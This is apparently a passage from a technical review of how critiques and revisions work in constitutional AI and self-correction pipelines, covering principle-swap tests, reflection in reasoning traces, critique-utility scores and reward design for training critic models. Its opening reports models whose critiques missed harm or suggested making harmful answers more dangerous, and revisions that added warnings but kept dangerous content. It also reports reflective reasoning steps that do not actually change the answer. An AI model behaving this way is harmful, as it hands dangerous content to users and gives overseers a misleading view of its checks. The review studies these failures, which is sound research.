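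Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 failed mainly at the critique step, where they didn't identify their answers as harmful. Some critiques suggested improvements that could have made a harmful answer more dangerous. Llama 3.1's critiques often applied the principle correctly and identified the harm, but its revisions added warnings and left the dangerous content in place. A lenient judge of adherence could easily miss this failure because the revision does mention the danger. The reasoning model failed in both ways.

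After the procedure, Qwen-2.5 still scored 82.1% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, but when asked whether a particular action was wrong, it almost always answered no. Lack of knowledge alone therefore does not explain why the critics failed to recognize problems. The form of the critique request may matter as much as the principle in it.

The study never had models revise their answers without a critique, so it can't show how much the critiques contributed. The revision prompt told each model to refuse if the question itself was harmful, whatever the critique had concluded, but Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 still often gave harmful answers. A favorable critique may have made a refusal less likely, or a model that missed the harm when critiquing may have missed it again when revising. Revisions of the same answers without critiques would have helped separate these explanations.

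### Swapping the principle

A principle-swap test would show more directly whether a principle affects the revision through the critique. In this test, the model critiques the same first answer under two different principles, then revises that answer separately from each critique. If the two revisions are indistinguishable, the choice of principle made no difference.

Each principle in the constitutional pipeline has two halves, a critique request and a revision request. Either could change the revision, so they have to be swapped separately. Let R(p, q) be the distribution of revisions when the critique request comes from principle p and the revision request from principle q. Comparing R(p, p) with R(q, p) isolates the effect of the critique, and comparing R(p, p) with R(p, q) isolates the effect of the revision request. Each combination needs several revisions. A judge can then read each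 revision and guess which principle supplied the half that varied. A judge who can't tell will be right about 50% of the time.

Suppose a tenant asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One principle forbids legally risky advice, and the other asks for the reply of a caring friend. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What differs between the two sets of revisions | Judge identifies the principle |
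|---|---|
| Critique request and revision request | 90% |
| Revision request only | 88% |
| Critique request only | 53% |

Here the principle has a large effect, but almost none of it comes through the critique. Given these results, a builder could drop the critic, or make the revision request neutral and see whether the reviser then relies on the critique. The two principles being swapped should require clearly different things, because swapping two of the many that forbid harm in general would probably change little even if the reviser followed every critique closely.

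No published study appears to have run this test on constitutional revisions. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the extent to which a constitutional model follows a specific principle "has yet to be investigated". Their own tests cover individual principles, but they have models choose between two ready-made responses rather than write critiques or revisions. In those tests, fine-tuned models did well on principles that say what to avoid and struggled with those that say what to do.

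*Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) comes closest to a swap, in an experiment on medical interviews. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor and another played a patient. A third acted as critic and gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback, and the doctor then repeated the interview. Only the critic's instructions varied: a detailed guide to communicating with patients, a shorter guide to empathy, a bare statement that the feedback was for a doctor, or no guidance. The doctor never saw these instructions, so they could affect the second interview only through the critique.

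215 people compared the final interviews on six aspects of communication. The detailed guide did best on building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. There was no clear difference in gathering or giving information. The detailed guide did worse than both the bare statement and no guidance on making sure patients knew how to look after their health. The bare statement was indistinguishable from no guidance on all six aspects.

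These results suggest that a detailed constitution can act through a critique, while a vague one may add nothing. The evidence is weaker than the number of raters implies, because Redgate and colleagues used two medical cases and produced one final interview per constitution for each, so everyone compared the same eight conversations. Adding raters makes the ratings of those eight more precise, but it can't show whether another interview under the same constitution would turn out the same way. The detailed constitution also had an advantage because the rating questions came from the same framework. And the second interview was a new conversation rather than a revision of a fixed text. A proper swap test on written answers would avoid most of these problems and would be cheap to run.

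### Reflection inside reasoning traces

The same question applies within a single response from a reasoning model. These models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and they often reach a solution early in the trace and then check it. The early solution serves as the first answer and the checking as the critique.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. Another model marked each line of a trace that stated a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its findings. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection, then compared the two answers. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took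 up 16.8% to 47.8% of the trace and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because it counts reflections that correctly keep a right answer together with those that fail to fix a wrong one. A more informative measure is how often reflection corrects a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, averaged 84.7% accuracy with full reasoning and 80.9% when a detector stopped the trace at the first answer. If the detector worked well, reflection corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting any right ones it spoiled.

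That is a modest benefit, and it seems hard to increase by training on examples of correction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on traces in which the share of problems showing a successful correction ranged from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6% regardless of the share. In another experiment, training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. So even checks that change nothing may improve training data, for reasons unrelated to correction.

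Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks that reasoning models make after giving an answer. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers this way, all for formatting, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. They then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the wrong answer, and used instructions and examples to make the model look for the cause of the error and change its approach. This corrected 43 of the 62. They did not test a plain retry for comparison, and the instructions may have revealed that the answer was wrong, so the improvement can't all be attributed to richer reflection. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked itself more effectively without such help.

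### Repeating the mistake that the critique described

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so a failed correction is easy to see. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a more open task. They asked eight models for trick questions that were not already in a psychological test, each with an obvious wrong answer and a single right one. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. In a separate condition, it tried again without advice.

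The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the 44% includes questions that had passed the first time. Among those that had failed, about 27% of second attempts passed, barely more than the 23% of first attempts. Second attempts did slightly worse than first ones when the models had to invent questions (13% against 17%), but better when they had to find and adapt existing puzzles (44% against 29%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second attempts, since failed questions probably came more often from weaker models and harder prompts. Even so, much of the overall gain seems to come from having another try. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and only a written explanation of the failure did better.

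Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that unrelated attempts would have matched 74.7% of the time, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The difference of about 11 percentage points is enough to show that the critiques did not steer models away from the fault they had just described, but it is much smaller than the 85.4% figure alone suggests.

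A model can state a rule and break it. In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the psychological test. After the question failed, the model gave the same justification and submitted the same puzzle again.

Another way to measure dependence is to alter a step inside a trace and see whether the model's confidence in its answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, give an example from Nemotron3-Nano in which altering a verification step changed the confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. They call such steps decorative. They also describe cases in which a model did not use its own verification and gave a wrong answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning on rebus puzzles, cites this concern as a reason not to take reflective language at face value.

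### Corrections without a critique

A model can also correct a mistake without critiquing it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 near the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one example, the mistake carried through the whole trace to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning an error.

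On a set of school mathematics problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family made such silent corrections in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made open corrections in 42.7% of cases and silent ones in 20.1%. Phan and colleagues used new problems to test whether the models had memorised the answers. They also hid the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, to test whether the models had ignored that reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Silent correction persisted in both tests.

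They also found a pattern in the models' internal activations that distinguished silent corrections from ordinary answers. Adding this pattern to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on the problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Models therefore make some corrections without writing a critique, which would help to explain why direct revisions often do as well as revisions that follow a critique.

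Silent correction was much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. It occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary problems, partly because the reasoning was usually right. Among the school problems where the reasoning had gone wrong, the models silently recovered in 5% to 11%. A model has a fair chance of noticing a planted error because it probably wouldn't have made that error itself, whereas its own errors tend to come from something it doesn't understand. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a model repairs its own work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results fit this, since both of their revisers fixed planted errors more often than real ones when they had no feedback.

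### Telling a sound "no change" from an idle one

A critic that finds nothing wrong may have checked the answer properly or may approve of everything. The two look identical in any single case, and they can look almost identical in the totals. Suppose that 5% of first answers break a principle, and that two critics decide whether to keep or revise each answer (again with invented figures):

| Critic | Good answers kept | Flawed answers kept | All answers kept |
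|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 89.8% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |

Critic A is nearly useless, because its verdict hardly depends on whether the answer is flawed. Critic B catches four flaws in five. Yet the overall rates at which they ask for changes differ by only about three percentage points, so a builder who tracked only those rates could barely tell the critics apart. Telling them apart requires a set of answers whose quality is already known, with enough flawed ones to measure how often each critic catches flaws. Some of the flaws should come from the model's real outputs, because planted ones may be too easy to catch.

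The test makes sense only if the pipeline can leave an answer unrevised. In *Reflect*, the model scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises only if a score falls below 3. Bell and colleagues included this step partly to save computation and partly because needless revision can introduce new violations. Their later method, Reflect-Reasoning, replaces the scores with a short written assessment that ends in a decision to keep or revise the answer.

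How readily a model keeps an answer depends on its training as well as its judgement. To encourage revision in the first stage of Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues discarded some of the examples that ended in "keep", so that two-thirds of the training set showed a revision. A model trained on this mixture may revise too often. The second stage counters this by penalising a revision when a judge prefers the model's own draft.

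A builder can check a critic's decisions to keep answers unchanged by directly revising a sample of those answers and asking a judge about each principle separately. If the direct revisions often remove a real violation, the critic has been approving answers that needed revision.

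## Scoring a critique by the improvement it produces

A judge can score a critique by reading it or by looking at the revision it leads to. Reading takes less work and doesn't require a reviser. Scoring by the revision suits a pipeline better, because a critique that reads well but never improves an answer is useless there. The main weakness of scoring by the revision is that the answer might have improved just as much without the critique.

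### Scores that come from reading

The simplest test checks only the critic's verdict. In CriticBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues (2024), the critic analyses a solution and declares it right or wrong, and the critique counts as good if the verdict is correct. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to check critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of these (26.0% of all critiques) contained a poor analysis, such as one that missed the real error in a wrong solution.

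The students also rated 14.6% of the critiques as good even though the verdict was wrong. This figure deserves little weight because, under their instructions, a critique with a wrong verdict was poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved a faulty solution would have counted as good if its analysis agreed with that verdict.

A more thorough method scores every statement in the critique. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, had GPT-4 split each critique into its smallest self-contained statements. Precision is the share of those statements that are true. Recall is the share of the statements in a reference critique, also by GPT-4, that the critique covers. The overall score combines them:

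F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a critique makes five statements, four of them true, and covers four of the eight statements in the reference. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. The method penalises short critiques, even if they name the one fault that matters. Critiques by people averaged 3.3 statements, against 8.1 for critiques by models. The human critiques were more precise than those by GPT-3.5 but scored lower overall.

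### Corrected-answer accuracy

Where answers are either right or wrong, the revision gives a simple score:

accuracy = number of corrected answers that are right / number of answers critiqued.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark on this measure, with 2,093 questions from eight sets, mostly mathematics. The model checks a solution step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a corrected solution from that point. In one example, three people mow lawns together for two hours. The first answer rounds down each person's total and gets nine. The critique is that half-finished lawns count when people work together, and the correction adds their rates and gets ten. A critique that only declared the answer wrong would have passed CriticBench's test, but here it would have received credit only if the correction was also right.

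Half of the solutions supplied by other models were already right, so a critic that approved of everything would score about 50%. More generally, if a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of those that stay right, and f the share of wrong ones that the model fixes, then

accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

The share of right answers kept (k) and the share of wrong answers fixed (f) are worth reporting separately. Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.8% on the mixed set and fixed 41.5% of the answers in a separate, all-wrong set. If the wrong answers in both sets were equally hard to fix, k was about 70%, so the model spoiled about three in ten right answers.

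The 50% baseline is too easy in another way, because it ignores what the model could do without any solution to correct. The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets, in per cent:

| Model | Answers directly | Corrects its own answers | Corrects other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
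| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

In the last column, every model beats 50% by at least 5 points. But four of the six would have done as well or better by discarding the other model's solution and answering the question themselves. Five of the six also made their own answers worse.

Tang and colleagues report that only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved its own answers, but this result is doubtful. When it answered directly, o1-mini scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while every other model scored at least 86.7%. On College Math it scored 20.1%, about half the next lowest score. A reasoning model is unlikely to be that bad at easy questions, so many of its direct answers may have been in a format the grader could not read, which the second attempt fixed. On the other sets, self-correction lowered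 its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. All these models are now old, but a builder testing new ones could also mistake a corrected format for a better answer.

### Critique utility

Most critiques in a constitutional pipeline concern answers that are neither right nor wrong, so their scores have to come from comparisons. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* defines critique utility as the probability that a judge prefers a revision made with the critique to the first answer. To estimate it, the reviser writes M revisions from the same critique, and each earns a preference score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss against the first answer:

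CU(c) ≈ (1/M) × [PS(y₁, y₀) + … + PS(y_M, y₀)].

Here y₁ to y_M are the revisions, y₀ is the first answer and PS is the preference score. Yu and colleagues used five revisions per critique when they collected training data. The judge compared each revision with the first answer twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would give each revision one win and one loss, so the utility would be 0.5.

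If the ten judgments of one critique are seven wins, two ties and one loss, its utility is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.8.

This is a rough estimate. The two judgments of one revision are not independent, so the effective sample is closer to five than ten. If a critique's true utility is 0.7 and ties are rare, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.2. Averages over hundreds of critiques are much more reliable, and a builder needs those averages to compare critics.

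Critique utility also measures how often the revision is better, not how much better it is, so a revision that fixes a comma can score 1, the same as one that corrects a diagnosis.

### Subtracting the direct revision

A utility of 0.8 looks impressive until one asks how often the reviser would have beaten the first answer without a critique. If direct revisions of the same answer score 0.7, the critique has added only 0.1. The quantity to report is therefore

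CU(with the critique) − CU(direct revision),

using the same first answers, reviser and judge for both terms. Yu and colleagues measured direct revision, under the name "self-refinement", and list it as a rival method. They did not subtract it from the critics' scores. The differences in the next two tables are new calculations from their results.

In these tests, Llama models revised their own answers in dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and programming. Each reviser wrote one revision per critique, and GPT-4 compared the revision with the first answer. The table shows critique utility out of 100 for critics that had not yet been trained on it.

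| Critic | Critique utility | Minus direct revision |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 72.6 | |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | −9.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | −2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | +9.6 |

Every critic's raw score is well above 50, so each appears to help. After the subtraction, four of the seven make no improvement or make the results worse, and only Llama 3 70B makes a large difference. The effects also vary by task. The critic Llama 2 7B looks almost neutral on average, but it raised utility by 8.3 points in dialogue and lowered it by 14.2 in summarization.

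The choice of reviser changes the result even more:

| Reviser | Direct revision | With Llama 3 8B as critic | Difference | With Llama 3 70B as critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7 | 72.1 | +13.4 | 78.9 | +20.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.4 | 78.5 | +7.1 | 85.0 | +13.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2 | 78.2 | +6.0 | 85.6 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 71.0 | −2.2 | 75.9 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.5 | 79.4 | −8.1 | 85.5 | −2.0 |

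A critic's raw utility score can be misleading without the reviser's unaided score for comparison. The 8B critic has its highest raw utility, 79.4, with the strongest reviser, but it also does the most harm there, because that reviser scores 87.5 without a critic. All seven critics lowered the strongest reviser's utility.

Even with the subtraction, the result can depend on how revisions are scored. GPT-4 also rated each revision from 1 to 10, and direct revision averaged 5.97, while revisions with critiques from Llama 2 7B averaged 6.08. The critiques therefore slightly lowered the win rate but slightly raised the average rating, presumably because some of the improvements were large. With the strongest reviser, every one of these critics did harm by both measures. Builders should report both and be wary of any conclusion that holds for only one.

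### Whether critiques that read better also revise better

Two studies from 2024 suggest that a critique's reading score predicts the quality of the revision. If so, nobody would need to run the reviser to score a critique. Sun and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same answer and had GPT-4 revise the answer once from each. Both GPT-4 and people more often preferred the revision made from the critique with the higher F1.

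Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, gave two revisers critiques from three sources. GPT-4 rated the critiques from 1 to 10 against references that people had checked, which had a fixed rating of 8. The revisions have two different scales. In mathematics and programming, the figure is the percentage that passed an objective check:

| Source of the critique | Rating of the critique | InternLM2 20B's revisions that pass | Llama 2 70B's revisions that pass |
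|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2 20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-checked | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

In the other five tasks, which include translation and summarization, GPT-4 rated the revisions from 1 to 10 as well:

| Source of the critique | Rating of the critique | InternLM2 20B's revisions | Llama 2 70B's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 5.63 | 5.71 | 5.54 |
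| InternLM2 20B | 6.85 | 5.80 | 6.32 |
| Human-checked | 8.00 | 7.48 | 7.11 |

Better-rated critiques led to better revisions in every column. InternLM2's rating of 7.53 is probably a mistake, though. It would make the model's critiques nearly as good as the human-checked ones, yet they led to far fewer passing revisions. It also conflicts with the model's average of 6.03 over all nine tasks, which would require a rating of about 5.0 for mathematics and programming. The same calculation for Llama 2 70B gives exactly its published average. With 5.0 in place of 7.53, the ratings match the pass rates better.

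GPT-4 drafted the human-checked critiques with access to the correct answers, and people then corrected the drafts, so these critiques also had an advantage that has little to do with how well they read. Lan and colleagues also tested revision without a critique, averaging the results over many models. In mathematics and programming, 14.4% of revisions passed with no critique, 13.0% with the model's own and 43.7% with a human-checked one. In the other tasks, the average ratings were 5.16, 5.48 and 7.12. Compared with no critique, self-critiques lowered the pass rate by 1.4 percentage points and raised the average rating by 0.32 points, while human-checked critiques raised the pass rate by 29.3 percentage points and the average rating by 1.96 points.

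The gaps between critiques in these studies were often wide. A comparison across two of the papers suggests that reading scores are much less helpful for choosing between critics that are closer together. Auto-J and UltraCM are models fine-tuned to write critiques.

| Critic | Reading score in CriticEval (1–10) | Critique utility, from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 4.21 | 69.7 |
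| UltraCM 13B | 4.12 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.12 | 72.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.70 | 73.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.44 | 70.8 |

The two specialists have the two lowest utilities in the table, although their reading scores are as high as any. The comparison is loose because the requests, answers and prompts differed between the papers, but it does not support the idea that a builder can pick a critic by reading its critiques.

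Human evaluation gave a similar result. Yu and colleagues had three doctoral students compare a critic trained on critique utility with three other critics, over 200 answers. One was the much larger Llama 3 70B, and another had been trained to write critiques that a model judge preferred when reading them. The students preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques to Llama 3 70B's by 66.0% to 15.5%, but to those of the critic trained on the judge's preferences by only 38.0% to 29.5%. When they compared the revisions, the utility-trained critic led each rival by roughly 20 percentage points. Training on the judge's preferences had made the critiques more appealing without improving the revisions.

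Any two of the students also gave the same verdict more often on revisions (73.5% to 79.5% of them) than on critiques (58.5% to 63%). Scoring a critique by the revision it produces therefore also has a practical advantage, since people find it easier to compare two answers than two critiques.

### Changing the critic or the reviser

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues tested the relation between critiques and improvement by changing one role at a time. In one set of comparisons, they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the first answer and the reviser the same. In the other, they replaced a smaller reviser with a larger one and kept the first answer and the critique the same. Each comparison covered 1,000 writing tasks from WritingBench. One judge rated the critique without seeing the revision, another rated the revision's adherence to the critique, and the benchmark's own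 evaluator measured gain. The table shows how each score changed with the larger model, on a 10-point scale.

| Larger critic | Reviser | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 32B | Qwen3 4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| 8B to 32B | Qwen3 8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| 8B to 32B | Qwen3 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| 8B to 70B | Llama 3.2 3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
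| 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

| Larger reviser | Critic | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 32B | Qwen3 32B | same critique | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| 8B to 32B | Qwen3 32B | same critique | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| 3B to 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | same critique | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| 8B to 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | same critique | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger critics always wrote better-rated critiques, but revisers followed those critiques slightly less closely on average. Larger revisers raised adherence by more than a point each time and raised gain by an average of 0.39, compared with 0.09 for larger critics.

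Some of the larger critics' advice was too ambitious for the reviser. For a story about martial arts, the 8B critic asked for a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser, Qwen3 8B, made most of them. The 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but adherence was lower, 3.50 against 8.75, because the reviser added a few symbols and left the structure alone. In another case, the larger critic asked for figures on two pairs of earphones, which the reviser had no way to look up. Kim and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the pattern, so they illustrate how it can happen but don't show how often it does.

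The critic's size may still matter, since gain rose in all five comparisons, even where adherence fell. When a critique contains more requests, the reviser can carry out a smaller share of them and still improve the answer more. The rise of 0.094 for Qwen3 8B equals 0.94 on the benchmark's usual 100-point scale, about as much as the same reviser gained from a direct revision in the later experiment. The gains from larger revisers also lack a direct-revision baseline. The comparison does show that a rating of the critique alone poorly predicts how well a particular reviser will use it.

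### Objections to scoring by the revision

**A strong reviser improves the answer even without a critique.** Subtracting the direct revision's score keeps the critic from getting credit for that improvement, but it leaves little room to measure how much a good critic helps. When direct revisions already beat 87.5% of first answers, a perfect critic can add at most 12.5 points. In that case, a judge can compare the two revisions with each other instead of with the first answer. Harder requests, on which direct revision often fails, would also leave more room.

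A weak reviser can fail to apply good advice, so the choice of reviser should depend on the purpose of the score. Someone choosing a critic for an existing pipeline should score it with that pipeline's reviser and count unusable advice against the critic. Someone who wants to know whether the advice was sound should repeat the test with a stronger reviser and rerun the direct-revision condition with it. If the critic helps only the stronger reviser, its critiques are probably correct but too demanding for the weaker one, and one could prompt the critic to suggest fewer and more local changes.

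**Judges favour style or length.** Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results showed that this can badly distort a comparison between revisions made with and without feedback. Yu and colleagues told their judges not to let length influence them, but judges may not follow that instruction. A builder can control for length by comparing only revisions of similar length or by setting the same word limit for both conditions. Giving the judge a reference also helps. When Lan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a human-checked critique as a reference, the correlation between its ratings of critiques and people's ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.66, and they saw no sign that it favoured longer critiques. A judge of revisions could similarly be given a list of requirements or a question about the flaw identified in the critique.

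A second judge can show whether the scores depend on the first judge's preferences. After gpt-oss-120B had scored 800 critiques, four for each of 200 requests, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore them together with their revisions. Excluding ties, the two judges agreed on which of two critiques was better 77.9% of the time. That is good enough for averages, but more than a fifth of the individual comparisons would change with the judge. Two judges can also share a bias, so agreement doesn't replace the checks on length.

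If the critic solves the problem and writes the solution into the critique, the reviser only has to copy it, and the score then measures how well the critic answers questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants critiques that explain a fault or teach a model to find one. It may not matter to someone who only wants better answers, though letting the critic write them directly would take less compute.

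*RealCritic* is especially vulnerable to this problem because one model writes both the critique and the correction in a single response. Tang and colleagues wrote a checking prompt to catch models that solved the problem before writing the critique, or that named an error and then worked around it. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required procedure. But a model that writes the critique first can still solve the problem from scratch in the correction, so the order of the text does not show that the correction used the critique.

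A separate reviser makes the test cleaner, and a program can mask the final answer, as in *Feedback Friction*. Another useful condition gives the reviser the critic's proposed answer without its reasoning. If that works as well as the full critique, the reasoning contributed nothing to the score. When the critique is based on written principles, the proposed answer is usually a replacement sentence, such as a politer refusal. The builder can remove those sentences, keep the descriptions of the faults, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

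## Training critics on what the reviser achieves

A score for critiques can also serve as a reward for training the critic. In most published methods, the critic writes several critiques of one answer, the reviser rewrites the answer from each of them, and a program or a judge scores the results. Reinforcement learning then makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that received high rewards. The methods differ mainly in what they reward.

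### Comparing critiques of the same answer

Raw scores would make a poor reward. A critique of an easy request would earn more than an equally good critique of a hard one, and any critique would earn more with a stronger reviser. Several methods therefore use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each critique only with other critiques of the same answer. If the critiques in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_N, critique i has the advantage

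A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four revisions score 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63.

All four critiques share the request, the first answer and the reviser, so none of these can explain why one critique scored higher than another. A stronger reviser that added a point to every revision's score would leave the advantages unchanged. The comparison therefore partly replaces a direct revision, because whatever the reviser would have gained without a critique is, on average, present in every score and cancels out.

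Comparing critiques within a group does not remove the effect of luck, since a critique may earn a high reward only because its revision happened to go well. Averaging the rewards of several revisions per critique reduces this noise but requires more compute. A group also provides no training signal if all its critiques earn the same reward, as happens when the answer is too flawed for any revision to fix.

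### Rewarding a correct revision

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* and called their method CTRL. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, as the starting point for both the critic and the reviser, and trained only the critic further. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

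Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the critic on critiques written with the help of test results. The model saw, for instance, an input on which the program failed, and wrote a critique without mentioning this hint. It then learned to write the same critique without seeing the hint. They also tried an older form of reinforcement learning that needs a second network to predict each critique's reward. That network's predictions were unstable, so they switched to GRPO, which doesn't need one.

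The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all programs:

| Critic | Right after one revision | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first programs) | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Untrained, but shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
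| Trained with reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained one did with them. Revisions based on its critiques repaired about as many programs as those based on GPT-4o's, and broke fewer correct ones. Xie and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, but the untrained critic's gain of half a point suggests that a second pass alone would have achieved little.

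The gains were smaller elsewhere and did not always carry over to another reviser. When GPT-4o revised its own programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, it scored 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one.

As a side effect of training, more programs ran out of time. On LiveCodeBench, this happened to 16.61% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder revised with the trained critic, compared with 10.54% of its first programs. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions. Slow methods recommended by the critic may be another explanation. One of the critiques they print recommends checking every possible substring with nested loops, which is easy to get right but slow on long inputs.

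### Why critics also need a reward for their verdicts

A critic trained only on correct revisions may never learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed this with a small critic for school mathematics. They tried three rewards:

- **Correctness:** 1 if the revision is right, 0 if it is wrong.
- **Difference:** the revision's correctness minus the first answer's.
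- **Correction:** 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 for any wrong revision.

The correctness and difference rewards made the critic conservative. The reviser spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic aggressive, so the reviser fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Under every reward, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right or wrong answers and less accurate on the other kind.

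A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic cannot tell whether an answer is right and gives it probability p. If the critic approves, the reviser keeps the answer. If it objects, the reviser fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Under the correctness reward, objecting is the better choice only if

(1 − p)f > pb.

Under the correction reward, the right-hand side shrinks to 0.2pb. If p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and b = 0.5 (invented figures), the left side is 0.10, and the right side is 0.25 under the correctness reward and 0.05 under the correction reward. The same uncertain critic should therefore approve everything under the correctness reward and object to everything under the correction reward. It would get more reward in either case by learning to recognise wrong answers, but neither reward trains this skill directly.

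Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging the initial answer. In the second, it earns the correctness reward plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter reviser initially got 45.74% right. It reached 53.86% with a critic trained as in CTRL and 58.40% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85.20% of the time, compared with 71.42% for the CTRL critic. Over three test sets, the average advantage over CTRL's training was 3.9 percentage points for this model and 3.6 for a smaller one.

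Training a critic to give correct verdicts does not ensure better revisions either. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8%, but the share of right answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through shallow reasoning and gave vague advice.

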